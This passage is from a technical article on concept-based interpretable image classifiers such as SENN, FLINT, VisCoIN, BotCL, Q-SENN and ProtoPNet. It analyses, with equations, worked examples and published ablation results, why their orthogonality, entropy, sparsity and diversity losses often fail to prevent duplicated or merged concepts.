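In other words, the output weights may change only about as fast as the concepts do. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could not easily enforce this directly, so they add a penalty to the loss instead:

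‖∇f(x) − Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x)‖

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the product rule, ∇f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x), so the penalty equals ‖Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖. It is zero if the output weights θᵢ are constant near x.

This penalty can fail to keep the weights stable when concepts are duplicated. If concepts 1 and 2 both have the activation h, their part of the sum is h·(∇θ₁ + ∇θ₂), which is zero whenever θ₁ + θ₂ stays constant. The two weights could be 3 and 2 on one photograph and 8 and −3 on a very similar one without increasing the penalty. A user would see the second concept switch from evidence for the class to evidence against it, which is the kind of instability the condition was meant to prevent.

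### Why reconstruction and sparsity allow copies

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for the concepts themselves:

- Fidelity: the concepts preserve the relevant information in the image.
- Diversity: a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an image.
- Grounding: a person can understand each concept immediately.

The decoder is meant to ensure fidelity, and a sparsity penalty that keeps most activations low is meant to encourage diversity. For grounding, the user sees the training images that activate each concept most strongly.

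As in XNN, reconstruction discourages copies only while a new concept would still noticeably improve the rebuilt image. SENN's decoder also has to rebuild the whole image, which favours concepts that capture whatever takes up many pixels. XNN's sparse reconstruction was designed to reduce this problem. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, SENN's concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns. It labelled one deer a ship, apparently because of the blue background.

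A sparsity penalty limits how strongly concepts activate, but it doesn't prevent them from being similar. Suppose a concept for diagonal strokes has an activation of 4, and we replace it with two copies, each with an activation of 2. If both copies keep the original's output weight and decoder weights, and the decoder sums weighted activations, the class score and the rebuilt image stay the same. The usual ℓ1 sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute activations, is also 4 in both cases. The loss is therefore the same for one concept as for two copies at half strength.

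### What SENN's concepts turned out to be

Four graduate students, including Aman Hussain, Chris Hoenes and Ivan Bardarov, rebuilt SENN from scratch and reported the results in the blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They matched the original accuracy on MNIST handwritten digits and criminal-risk data, but not the quality of the explanations. Examples with sensible explanations were hard to find and unrepresentative. The students pointed out that sparsity doesn't guarantee non-overlapping concepts. They then replaced the autoencoder with a β-VAE, a variant that pushes the concepts towards statistical independence. This made individual concepts easier to interpret, but concepts 1 and 2 still overlapped in their example for the digit 7.

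Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2021), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, tested whether SENN needs its particular concepts at all. They shuffled the concept activations of each image, so that every output weight was multiplied by the activation of some other concept. Their supplement gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, next to that of their own system, FLINT:

| Dataset | SENN | FLINT |
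|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.5 | 87.6 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 0.3 | 74.9 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 10.9 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 17.5 | 74.4 |

A weighted sum stays about the same after shuffling if the activations are all about equal, or if the output weights for a class are all about equal. In the first case, the concepts are duplicates. In the second, the weight network determines the decision and the concepts only supply a common factor. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases, but on digits and sketches an explanation that names particular concepts would be misleading in both.

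Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, compared SENN's concepts with those of their own network and found more repetition in SENN's. On ImageNet, four of the SENN concepts they show responded to round objects or objects with round heads. This was a visual judgement about a competing method, and their own network also repeated concepts. It consists of an image classifier, a concept encoder, a second classifier that reads only the concepts, and an image decoder, all trained together. On CIFAR-10 each concept came to stand for one class, such as "cat" or "frog". With 15 concepts for the ten classes, two responded to horses, two to trucks and two to automobiles. The surplus concepts made practically no difference to accuracy, which was 91.51% with five concepts, 91.68% with ten and 91.58% with 15. This is partly because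 the network is designed to take the final label from the image classifier and not from the concepts.

### C-SENN: a decorrelation term for driving scenes

SENN's stability penalty requires the slope of every concept with respect to every pixel, which makes the network impractical for large photographs. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, worked with a modified version on photographs taken from cars, where the task is to decide whether the car can go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. The modified SENN's concepts were hard to interpret, so they added two loss terms. One pulls together the concept activations of images with the same correct action. The other is a decorrelation term from a method called Barlow Twins:

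Σⱼ (1 − Rⱼⱼ)² + λ · Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ Rⱼₖ²

Rⱼₖ is the cosine between the activations of concept j on the original images and those of concept k on copies in which noise replaces everything outside the detected objects. The first sum trains each concept to respond the same way with and without the background, a locality constraint that favours objects. The second sum is an orthogonality penalty on activations, much like the pull-away term. Training updates the concept encoder and the weight network together. The features come from part of a pretrained object detector, and Sawada and Nakamura do not specify whether its weights stay frozen.

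The 21 learned concepts had low correlations with each other and with the 21 concepts that people had labelled in the same images, such as "green light". One learned concept responded to the right-hand side of every object and another to the foot of every object. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts could offer new insights, and the right-hand side of objects is plausibly useful for deciding on a right turn. Still, few people would give these concepts as reasons, even though they are distinct from each other.

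Separating the concepts did not reduce accuracy. The average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections for each action, was 0.618, compared with 0.539 for the modified SENN and 0.610 for a network trained on the human concept labels. Sawada and Nakamura attribute the low correlations to the term that groups images by action, although the decorrelation term targets them directly. They publish no correlations for a network with only one of these terms, so the contribution of each is unclear.

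### FLINT: entropy instead of orthogonality

FLINT, the system from the shuffling test, uses separate networks for prediction and explanation. The predictor, an ordinary classifier, gives the label. The interpreter converts the outputs of some of the predictor's hidden layers into 24 to 36 explanation neurons, called attributes, and computes its own class scores as a weighted sum of them. A decoder rebuilds the image from the attributes. Parekh and colleagues train the predictor, attributes, output weights and decoder together. In a variant for existing classifiers, they freeze the predictor and train only the other three.

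Since the label doesn't pass through the attributes, the predictor keeps its accuracy. On four datasets, its accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that of the same network trained alone. But this also means the interpreter isn't perfectly faithful to the predictor. The two gave the same label on 98.7% of the digits, but on only 90.8% of the sketches.

FLINT has no orthogonality penalty. For diversity it relies on entropy, computed from a list of activations v as

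E(v) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σₗ exp(vₗ)

The entropy E is low when one attribute is far more active than the rest and highest when all are equally active. Training lowers the entropy of each image's activations, so that few attributes explain each image, and raises the entropy of the average activations over a batch, so that different images use different attributes. An ℓ1 penalty keeps the activations from growing too large.

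Four attributes and four images are enough to show the effect. Each cell lists the activations of attributes 1 to 4.

| Layer | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Entropy per image | Entropy of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same attribute every time | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| All attributes every time | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
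| A different attribute each time | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.12 | 1.39 |

Training favours a low first entropy and a high second one. This discourages layers in which a single attribute dominates on every input, and layers in which all attributes are active together.

They do not detect copies that share the work evenly with other attributes:

| Layer | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Entropy per image | Entropy of the average |
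|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of copies | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| Four distinct attributes | 5, 0, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 0.73 | 1.39 |

In the first layer, attributes 1 and 2 are identical, as are 3 and 4. In the second, all four differ. Both entropies and the ℓ1 penalty are the same for the two layers. Only the decoder works better with the distinct attributes, because they give each image its own pattern, while the duplicated attributes give images 1 and 2 the same pattern.

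The terms discourage duplicate attributes from firing together when one would be enough, since this raises the entropy per image. But two attributes that a person would both call "cat's ears" can fire on different drawings of cats and produce the pattern in the last row of the first table, which has the best possible score. The supplement describes a milder case from the sketches, in which two attributes that were important for cats detected similar patterns in the face and ears. Removing each in turn from the decoder's input suggested that one was more responsible for the left ear and the other for the right.

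### When the attributes turn into class scores

The pattern with the best entropy can also be a form of single-signal collapse. If the four images show a cat, a dog, a cow and a lion, a different attribute for each image may mean one attribute per class, and the explanation is again "a cat because it looks like a cat". Parekh and colleagues introduced the entropy of the average partly to keep the attributes from becoming a "reshuffled version of class logits" (class scores).

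That term may offer little protection. FLINT uses 25 attributes for the ten digits. Suppose each image raises its class's attribute to 5 and leaves the other 24 at zero. Over a balanced batch, ten attributes have an average activation of 0.5 and fifteen have an average of zero. The entropy of these averages is 3.19, compared with a maximum of 3.22 when all 25 are equally active, so fifteen idle attributes barely reduce it. Larger activations would reduce it more, but the ℓ1 penalty keeps activations small.

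The collapse occurred in practice when the interpreter took its input from the last block of ResNet-18. Only one attribute fired on any image, and each attribute fired for only one class. Parekh and colleagues found it hard to prevent this by adjusting the loss, so they moved the interpreter to earlier layers. Putting too much weight on agreement with the predictor also caused the collapse. They kept the entropy terms weak for ResNet as well, because such a deep network can easily make each attribute exclusive to one class.

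Using earlier layers lowers the interpreter's agreement with the predictor. In a test on the sketches, the two agreed on 96.0% of images when the interpreter used the 16th convolutional layer, 85.6% with the 13th, and 78.0% with the 9th. The features nearest the output make the score easiest to reproduce, but they also differ least from the score itself.

Using fewer attributes doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes duplicates less likely but merged concepts more likely. With four attributes instead of 25 on the digits, agreement fell from 98.8% to 87.4%, and attributes began to respond to patterns from too many classes.

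### VisCoIN: orthogonal weights on a frozen classifier

Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc returned to the problem with two colleagues in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, which presents VisCoIN. It is hard to see what a concept stands for in a large photograph, so VisCoIN feeds the concepts to an image generator. A user can multiply one activation by four and see how the generated picture changes. In one example, this enlarged a cowbird's red eye.

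VisCoIN keeps two large networks, the classifier and the generator, frozen. It trains three smaller parts together: the concept extractor, which reads the classifier's hidden layers; the output weights; and a translator that converts concepts into input for the generator. Although it descends from SENN and FLINT, VisCoIN therefore does not train its concepts jointly with the classifier. The labels it computes from the concepts were correct for 79.44% of bird photographs, compared with 80.56% for the frozen classifier. On car models, the figures were 79.89% and 82.28%.

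VisCoIN drops FLINT's entropy terms, so more concepts matter for each class. On average, 6.1 concepts have at least half the influence of the strongest one, compared with 3.4 in FLINT. VisCoIN accepts this increase partly because too much compression can make concepts resemble class scores.

To counter repeated concepts within a class, VisCoIN has an orthogonality penalty on the last layer of the concept extractor. This layer computes each concept as a weighted sum of feature maps, so its weights form a matrix with one row per feature map and one column per concept. The penalty scales every column to length 1 and pushes the columns towards being orthogonal. An appendix compares the bird network with and without it:

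| | Accuracy | Squared pixel error | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 79.44% | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| Without it | 79.25% | 0.171 | 0.556 | 9.43 |

LPIPS measures how different a photograph and its reconstruction look, and FID measures how far the reconstructions as a group are from real photographs. Lower is better for both. The gain in accuracy is about 11 of 5,794 test photographs. Reconstruction improved slightly by two measures and got worse by the third. The team gives more weight to LPIPS because another version of VisCoIN had a good FID but visibly poor reconstructions. None of the four columns measures duplication. The evidence for duplicates is the team's visual impression, and there is no published count of how many duplicates the penalty removed.

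### Orthogonal weights, identical concepts

The penalty may not remove duplicates reliably, because concepts with orthogonal weights can still have identical activations, as in the example of the black cap and the red eye. In VisCoIN, if two feature maps are identical, a concept with weights (1, 0) on them and another with weights (0, 1) have the same activations, although their columns are orthogonal and the penalty is zero.

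More generally, let C be the covariance matrix of the feature maps, which records how much each map varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Before any ReLU, the covariance between two concepts with weight columns w₁ and w₂ is

w₁ᵀ C w₂

Orthogonality means that w₁ᵀw₂ = 0. This guarantees zero covariance between the concepts only if the maps' covariance matrix C is a multiple of the identity, which requires the maps to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. For example, if two maps have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) give concepts that also have a correlation of 0.9. The columns (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which compute the scaled sum and difference of the maps, give uncorrelated concepts. The penalty is zero for both pairs, so it does not favor the uncorrelated one.

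Feature maps could plausibly be nearly identical, since hidden layers often form clusters of similar neurons. In VisCoIN, the maps come from earlier layers of the same concept extractor. Training updates these layers too, but the penalty doesn't cover them, so training can satisfy the penalty by moving the duplication one layer down.

Orthogonal directions may not be the better choice. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) compares sets of concept directions in two vision networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet. The directions learned without an orthogonality constraint were less redundant than the orthogonal set and covered a wider variety of concepts. This is consistent with the algebra, since directions that separate the concepts need not be orthogonal if the features are correlated.

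VisCoIN's other protection against copies is reconstruction, but the design weakens it. The generator takes 14 vectors for each bird photograph, and five of these come from an additional set of numbers that has no role in the classification, so the concepts don't have to account for the whole image. VisCoIN's consistency test does not detect copies, because it checks whether strengthening one concept changes different photographs in a similar way, and two copies could both pass. The generated pictures do show that some concepts are merged. On faces, strengthening one concept increased both squinting and beard, and in a version with a different generator, one concept controlled both smiling and long hair.

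### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Recent networks of this kind keep SENN's weighted sum but differ in how they treat redundancy. LCBM, from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), also learns concepts without concept annotations and explains a label by multiplying each concept by a weight that the network predicts. Where a dataset has annotated concepts, the evaluation scores the best match between learned and annotated ones. If each annotated concept is paired with its closest learned concept, duplicates lower the score only when they leave an annotated concept without a good match.

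*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to text. The main network and its concept module train together, and every prediction of the next piece of text depends on the concept module. One part of the module learns known concepts from labels, and a second, unlabelled part learns to rebuild whatever those concepts leave out. As with SENN, reconstruction alone doesn't stop the unlabelled part from repeating the known concepts, so an independence loss pushes the covariances between the outputs of the two parts towards zero. This discourages unlabelled concepts from duplicating labelled ones, but the loss only compares one part with the other, so two unlabelled concepts can still duplicate each other.

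## Keeping learned concepts different in content and in place: BotCL and Q-SENN

VisCoIN's penalty compares the weights that compute the concepts, which gives little control over what the concepts respond to. BotCL, from Osaka University, instead compares the image features that each concept picks out, so its concepts should differ in content. Q-SENN and its relatives, from Leibniz University Hannover, compare where in the image each concept responds, which should make the concepts respond in different places. Both BotCL and the Q-SENN family train their concepts for the classification task, without concept labels.

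### How BotCL turns attention into concepts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, give BotCL's classifier nothing but a short list of concept activations. BotCL computes them in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of patches, each with a feature vector Fₘ (128 numbers in the experiments on photographs).
2. Each concept k has a learned vector. BotCL adds a code for the patch's position to Fₘ and compares the result with the concept's vector. This gives an attention weight aₖₘ between 0 and 1 for every patch m. If the concept is absent, all its weights are close to 0.
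3. The concept activation is tₖ = tanh(Σₘ aₖₘ), where tanh keeps the sum below 1.
4. The concept feature is vₖ = Σₘ aₖₘFₘ, a weighted sum of the patches the concept attends to.

The class scores are weighted sums of the activations tₖ. The concept features vₖ are used only to train the concepts. A concept can learn to attend only to the left wing, but its feature still describes a wing and not a location, because vₖ leaves out the position code.

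### Consistency within a concept, distinctiveness between concepts

Two loss terms act on the concept features. For each concept, BotCL takes the images in the batch whose activation is above the batch average. Individual consistency rewards similar features across these images:

l_con = −(average over concepts of the mean cosine between vₖ on two different images)

Mutual distinctiveness adds up each concept's features over the same images, which gives its average feature v̄ₖ apart from scale, and penalises similarity between concepts:

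l_dis = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σₖ Σₗ≠ₖ cos(v̄ₖ, v̄ₗ)

where n is the number of concepts.

The consistency loss is a version of the purity term that XNN lacked. In the "A or B" case, a merged concept fires on three images with feature A and three with feature B. If A and B have orthogonal feature vectors, six of the 15 pairs of images have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 0.4, compared with 1 for a pure concept. The XNN group's objection still applies, since distances between a network's features need not match what people find similar. The term is also weak at its default weight of 0.01, where a layer in which every concept is merged this way has a total loss only 0.006 higher than a layer of pure concepts. And if A and B appear together in every image, a concept that attends to both has the same feature each time and is perfectly consistent.

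The distinctiveness loss can detect duplicate concepts that a penalty on activations misses. For example, two concepts for a cat's ears that fire on different drawings have orthogonal activations, but their average features are nearly the same.

Unlike the pull-away term, this loss doesn't square the cosines, so negative ones can offset positive ones. For example, four concepts whose average features are u, u, −u and −u have an average cosine of −1/3, the lowest possible for four vectors, even though they form two pairs of copies. Four orthogonal concepts would get a worse score of 0. This can happen only if the features take negative values. Otherwise, the lowest possible score is 0, and reaching it requires orthogonal averages.

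### Concepts missing from the batch

BotCL leaves a concept out of the distinctiveness loss if no image in the batch contains it. An absent concept has only faint attention weights, scattered over unrelated patches. If it were included, training would push the average of those patches away from the concepts that are present. The exclusion lets a concept stay inactive without penalty until an image contains it, and lets a network with more concepts than it needs leave some unused.

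The exclusion also weakens the comparison between rare concepts. Suppose two copies each fire for just one class, a different one of 200 equally common classes. A random batch of 64 images contains both classes only about 7% of the time, and the loss compares the copies only in those batches.

### What BotCL's two losses contributed

Wang and colleagues used 20 concepts for MNIST digits, 50 for images of 200 bird species, 50 for the first 200 ImageNet classes, and 15 for synthetic images of simple shapes. BotCL also needs a training signal beyond the usual classification loss. One version reconstructs the image, as SENN does. The other uses a contrastive loss, which makes the activations of two images similar if they share a class and dissimilar if they don't. The table shows accuracy in percent.

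| | Birds | ImageNet, 200 classes | MNIST | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 73.1 | 78.6 | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| SENN | 64.2 | 67.3 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 72.5 | 75.2 | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 69.3 | 72.0 | 98.3 | 78.5 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 74.0 | 79.5 | 98.0 | 99.8 |

Using fifty concepts thus didn't reduce accuracy on up to 200 classes, though accuracy fell with more classes. When Wang and colleagues set the weights of the consistency and distinctiveness losses to zero, accuracy dropped slightly on birds and hardly changed on ImageNet. Large weights made training fail. The contrastive loss made a much bigger difference to accuracy, especially on birds and synthetic images. It doesn't discourage duplicates, however, because copying a concept that separates two classes lowers the loss as much as adding a new concept that separates the same two.

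The bird and ImageNet datasets have no correct set of concepts to compare with, so it is harder to tell whether the two losses improved the concepts. In the synthetic images, five shapes determine the class and ten others are distractions. Changing the weights of the two losses there changed the measures of concept quality but left accuracy about the same. BotCL's concepts still often covered more than one shape. Their purity was 0.744 out of 1, compared with 0.978 for concepts found by simple clustering, which classified only 74.7% of the images correctly.

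Wang and colleagues also asked people to choose phrases for the learned concepts, then measured how similar the answers were across concepts. Lower similarity suggests fewer duplicates. On MNIST, BotCL scored 0.199, compared with 0.071 for hand-marked regions and 0.438 for random scribbles. On birds, the scores were 0.549, 0.512 and 0.574, in the same order. The researchers conclude that the concepts are distinct, but on birds BotCL's score was closer to the score for scribbles than to the score for hand-marked regions.

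### The feature diversity loss

The Hannover group's first network, the SLDD-Model, starts from an ordinary classifier with 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) train it with an added diversity loss, select 50 of the neurons, and connect each class to about five of them. They then fix these output weights and continue training so that the 50 neurons adapt to their classes. Since there are fewer neurons than classes, most neurons must connect to several classes, which makes it harder for them to become copies of class scores.

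Each neuron k has a feature map, with one value per patch p, and its activation fₖ is the average of that map. For the class the network predicts, with output weights wₖ, the loss is

sₖ(p) = softmaxₚ(map of k) · (fₖ / max f) · (|wₖ| / ‖w‖)

L_div = −Σₚ maxₖ sₖ(p)

The softmax turns each map into positive shares that add up to 1. The other two factors reduce the influence of neurons that barely respond to the image or barely matter for the class. Only the largest value at each patch counts toward the sum, so the sum is twice as large when two equally important neurons peak sharply at different patches as when they peak at the same one. Training minimises the classification loss plus β·L_div, with β = 0.196 for ResNet-50.

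The group measures success with a closely related metric, diversity@5. It takes the softmax maps of the five neurons with the largest weights for a class, finds the maximum across the maps at each patch, sums these maxima, and divides by five. Five maps with sharp peaks at different patches score 100%, and five identical maps score 20%.

The ablation compares the finished networks, with 50 neurons and at most five per class on average, trained with and without the loss:

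| | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | diversity@5 without | diversity@5 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 83.4% | 84.0% | 46.5% | 72.6% |
| Aircraft | 88.1% | 90.1% | 44.0% | 73.9% |
| North American birds (555 classes) | 80.7% | 81.7% | 35.1% | 85.3% |
| Cars | 91.1% | 92.0% | 43.7% | 74.8% |

Separation therefore improved accuracy here. With only five neurons per class, each duplicate wastes a fifth of the evidence. In the original bird network, where each class can use all 2,048 neurons, the loss raised diversity@5 from 50.2% to 98.9% and left accuracy unchanged at 86.6%.

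Separation in place was not enough to produce this gain. Without the factor fₖ / max f, diversity@5 on birds was 73.3%, slightly higher than with the full loss, but accuracy was back at 83.4%. Norrenbrock and colleagues included the factor so that the loss doesn't push neurons for absent features onto separate patches of background. Without the factor for output weights, neither accuracy nor diversity improved.

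The group later found that Diversity@5 depends on the scale of a map, because larger activations give sharper softmax peaks and a higher score if the peaks are already in different places. PIP-Net, a prototype network with very local responses, scored 20.5%, almost the minimum. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides each map by its average absolute value before applying the softmax. On this corrected measure, PIP-Net scored 99.1% on birds and the SLDD-Model 88.2%. A network with equally few weights per class, but without the diversity loss or the final round of training, scored 55.4%, so scale alone doesn't explain the SLDD-Model's advantage. Good separation in place doesn't guarantee useful concepts, however, since some of PIP-Net's neurons respond almost exclusively to one class.

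### Two concepts on one wing, one concept on two wings

A small example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the feature vector of a wing patch has four entries, for brown, grey, barred and plain, so a brown barred wing is (1, 0, 1, 0). A batch contains four birds, one for each combination of colour and pattern.

One concept responds to brown wings and another to barred wings. On the brown barred bird, both respond at the same place. BotCL's summed features are

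- brown: (1, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1, 1)
- barred: (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 2, 0)

Their cosine is 4/6 = 0.67, so by BotCL's measure they are similar but not copies. They differ only because colour and pattern vary separately in this batch. If every brown wing were barred and every grey wing plain, the two sums would be identical, because a concept feature contains everything in the patch, regardless of which property the attention responded to.

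Now suppose that two concepts respond to the same content in different places, one to the brown barred left wing and the other to the brown barred right wing. The table gives diversity@2, the group's measure for two neurons, assuming sharp peaks.

| Pair of concepts | Cosine in BotCL (lower is better) | diversity@2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and pattern of one wing, varying separately | 0.67 | 50% |
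| Colour and pattern of one wing, always together | 1 | 50% |
| Same pattern and colour on left and right wing | 1 | 100% |

BotCL's distinctiveness loss penalises the repeated wing, while the feature diversity loss gives it the best possible score. The feature diversity loss also discourages separate neurons for colour and pattern, though a person would accept these as two reasons. BotCL is more tolerant of this pair, but its consistency loss favours combining colour and pattern in one concept. The features of the two brown wings have a cosine of only 0.5, so a concept for "brown barred wing" would be more consistent than one for "brown wing".

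### Q-SENN and QPM

The Hannover group kept the feature diversity loss in its later networks. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) also restricts every output weight to −α, 0 or α, with one value of α for the whole layer, and repeats the cycle of choosing weights and retraining the neurons four times. On birds, diversity@5 rose from the SLDD-Model's 67.2% to 78.1%, and accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9%. (The SLDD-Model's figures differ from those in *Take 5* because the training setup changed.) Diversity@5 was 64.4% without the weight restriction and 70.9% without the repetition.

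Norrenbrock and colleagues explain the effect of equal weights by considering two classes that share a neuron. If the neuron has different weights for the two classes, a stronger activation can favour one over the other, so the neuron is useful as a detector of a whole class. With equal weights, a stronger activation raises both scores by the same amount, so the network needs other neurons to tell the classes apart. They also found that networks with higher diversity@5 tended to have less correlated neurons, so separating neurons in place seems to separate their activations somewhat.

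QPM tests how much duplication remains. It again trains the original network with the diversity loss, then solves an optimisation problem that selects 50 neurons and assigns exactly five to each class, all with a weight of 1. The optimisation mainly aims to give each class neurons that correlate with it. One additional term favours neurons with sharply localised maps. Another penalises selecting two neurons with similar patterns of correlation across the 200 classes, since the group says such neurons would otherwise develop towards the same concept. This second term would penalise selecting separate neurons for the left and right wings, because both wings belong to the same species.

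The table shows results on birds. "Similarity" is the cosine similarity between a neuron's activations and those of its closest match among the other 49 neurons, averaged over all neurons.

| Selection terms | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.6% | 0.339 |
| Local maps only | 84.4% | 0.335 |
| Different class profiles only | 85.0% | 0.227 |
| Both | 85.1% | 0.246 |

All four versions start from a network trained to separate its neurons by location, yet comparing class profiles still reduced similarity by about a third. Favouring local maps barely changed similarity. The corrected diversity score varied by less than two percentage points across the four versions, so it would not have revealed the remaining duplication. Accuracy differed between versions by about as much as it varies between training runs.

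These experiments vary the output weights and the selection of neurons but keep the diversity loss, so the ablation in *Take 5* is still the best evidence for the loss itself.

### Separate neurons that still merge concepts

Neither place nor class profiles show whether a neuron responds to only one feature. One QPM neuron distinguishes the bronzed cowbird from the very similar shiny cowbird by the bronzed cowbird's red eye. Between these two species, the neuron's activation rises by almost four times its average when the red eye is present. Across all 200 species, it is much less sensitive to red eyes because it also responds to other features of less similar birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues suspect that many of their neurons have one meaning among similar classes and several across the dataset.

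The classification loss can itself lead a neuron to merge concepts. If two species share four of their five neurons, only the fifth can separate them, so it gets nearly all of the gradient. This pushes it to respond to anything else typical of the species. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) estimate that in a small example with typical activations, the distinguishing neuron gets a gradient roughly 4,000 times larger than the shared ones.

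CHiQPM keeps the earlier networks' initial training settings and adds a loss that rewards all of the correct class's neurons equally and discourages the others. On bird images, this raised the match between neurons and human-labelled attributes from 3.0 to 3.8 on the group's scale. The share of neurons active on a typical image fell from 39.9% to 22.3%, while accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

CHiQPM also scores 99.9% on contrastiveness, which measures how cleanly a neuron's activations divide into "on" and "off". *DINO-QPM* (2026), which adapts large pretrained image networks, also uses this measure. Contrastiveness is computed for each neuron separately, so two identical neurons can both get a perfect score, and so can a neuron that switches on for both red eyes and black wings.

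## Part-prototype networks with orthogonality penalties: TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet

BotCL and the Q-SENN family compare what each concept picks out of an image, or where it responds. In a part-prototype network, an orthogonality penalty can instead act directly on the prototype vectors. ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network, had no such penalty, but TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet added one in 2021.

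### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed ProtoPNet to explain a label by pointing out that one part of the photograph looks like a certain part of a training photograph. It classifies in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each with a feature vector z.
2. Each class has ten prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as z. For each prototype p, the network finds the patch with the smallest squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖².
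3. It converts this distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.1 gives about 2.4.
4. The score of a class is a weighted sum of the similarities.

For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, for example, the similarity was 6.499 for a head prototype of that species and 4.392 for a wing prototype.

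Training has three stages. The first trains the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with the output weights fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of its class, so a user can see the prototype as part of a real photograph. The third adjusts only the output weights.

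On cropped photographs of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet's accuracy was between 76.1% and 80.2%, depending on the convolutional network it used. It was up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, though it was more accurate with two older networks, VGG16 and VGG19.

### Ten prototypes, one wing

Chen and colleagues show the three closest prototypes for two test photographs. For a Florida jay, all three are wings, and for a cardinal, all three are heads. The user sees three reasons for each bird, but they are probably all the same reason. Chen and colleagues present these matches as a success because each prototype locates the right part of the bird.

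ProtoPNet's loss has two terms that arrange the prototypes, in addition to the classification loss:

- The clustering loss is the squared distance between an image's patches and the prototypes of its own class, counting only the closest pair, averaged over images.
- The separation loss is the same quantity for the prototypes of all other classes, with a minus sign, so training makes this distance larger.

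Neither the clustering loss nor the separation loss compares two prototypes of the same class. Suppose an image of a jay lies at a squared distance of 0.1 from a wing prototype and 0.3 from a head prototype. The clustering loss counts only the 0.1, so it stays the same if the head prototype turns into a second wing prototype. The separation loss may even encourage this change. If the jay's head resembles the heads of other species, a head prototype is close to patches from their images, and moving it to a more distinctive part lowers the loss.

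The fixed output weights add another incentive. Suppose a wing prototype has a similarity of 4 on its own species and 1 on a rival species, while a head prototype has similarities of 4 and 3.

| Prototypes of the class | Score on its own species | Score on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Five wings, five heads | 40 | 20 |
| Ten wings | 40 | 10 |

In an ordinary explanation layer, a copy carries no penalty. Here it also improves the classification. Every prototype has a weight of 1 during the first stage, so a copy of the best part counts in full. If that part is the wing, copies are less useful for photographs in which it is hidden, because only another part can then bring the image close to a prototype of its class.

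Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, also find that unconstrained prototypes drift to the single most informative region. They attribute this to neural collapse, the tendency of a class's features to converge on one point late in training.

The later stages don't remove the copies. In the third stage, a sparsity penalty shrinks the weights between prototypes and other classes, but not the weights between prototypes and their own class. ProtoPNet's optional pruning removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mix of classes, and these prototypes usually represent background. It keeps duplicate wing prototypes if their nearest patches come from their own class.

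### TesNet: orthogonal prototypes within a class

*Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced TesNet, which keeps ProtoPNet's design but compares vectors differently. Its prototypes, which the paper calls basis concepts, have length 1, and the similarity between a patch and a prototype is their dot product. Each class again has ten prototypes, each a vector of 64 or 128 numbers.

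Let B be the matrix whose ten rows are the prototypes of one class. The orthonormality loss has the same form as the penalty on attention maps in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*:

L_orth = Σ over classes ‖BBᵀ − I‖²

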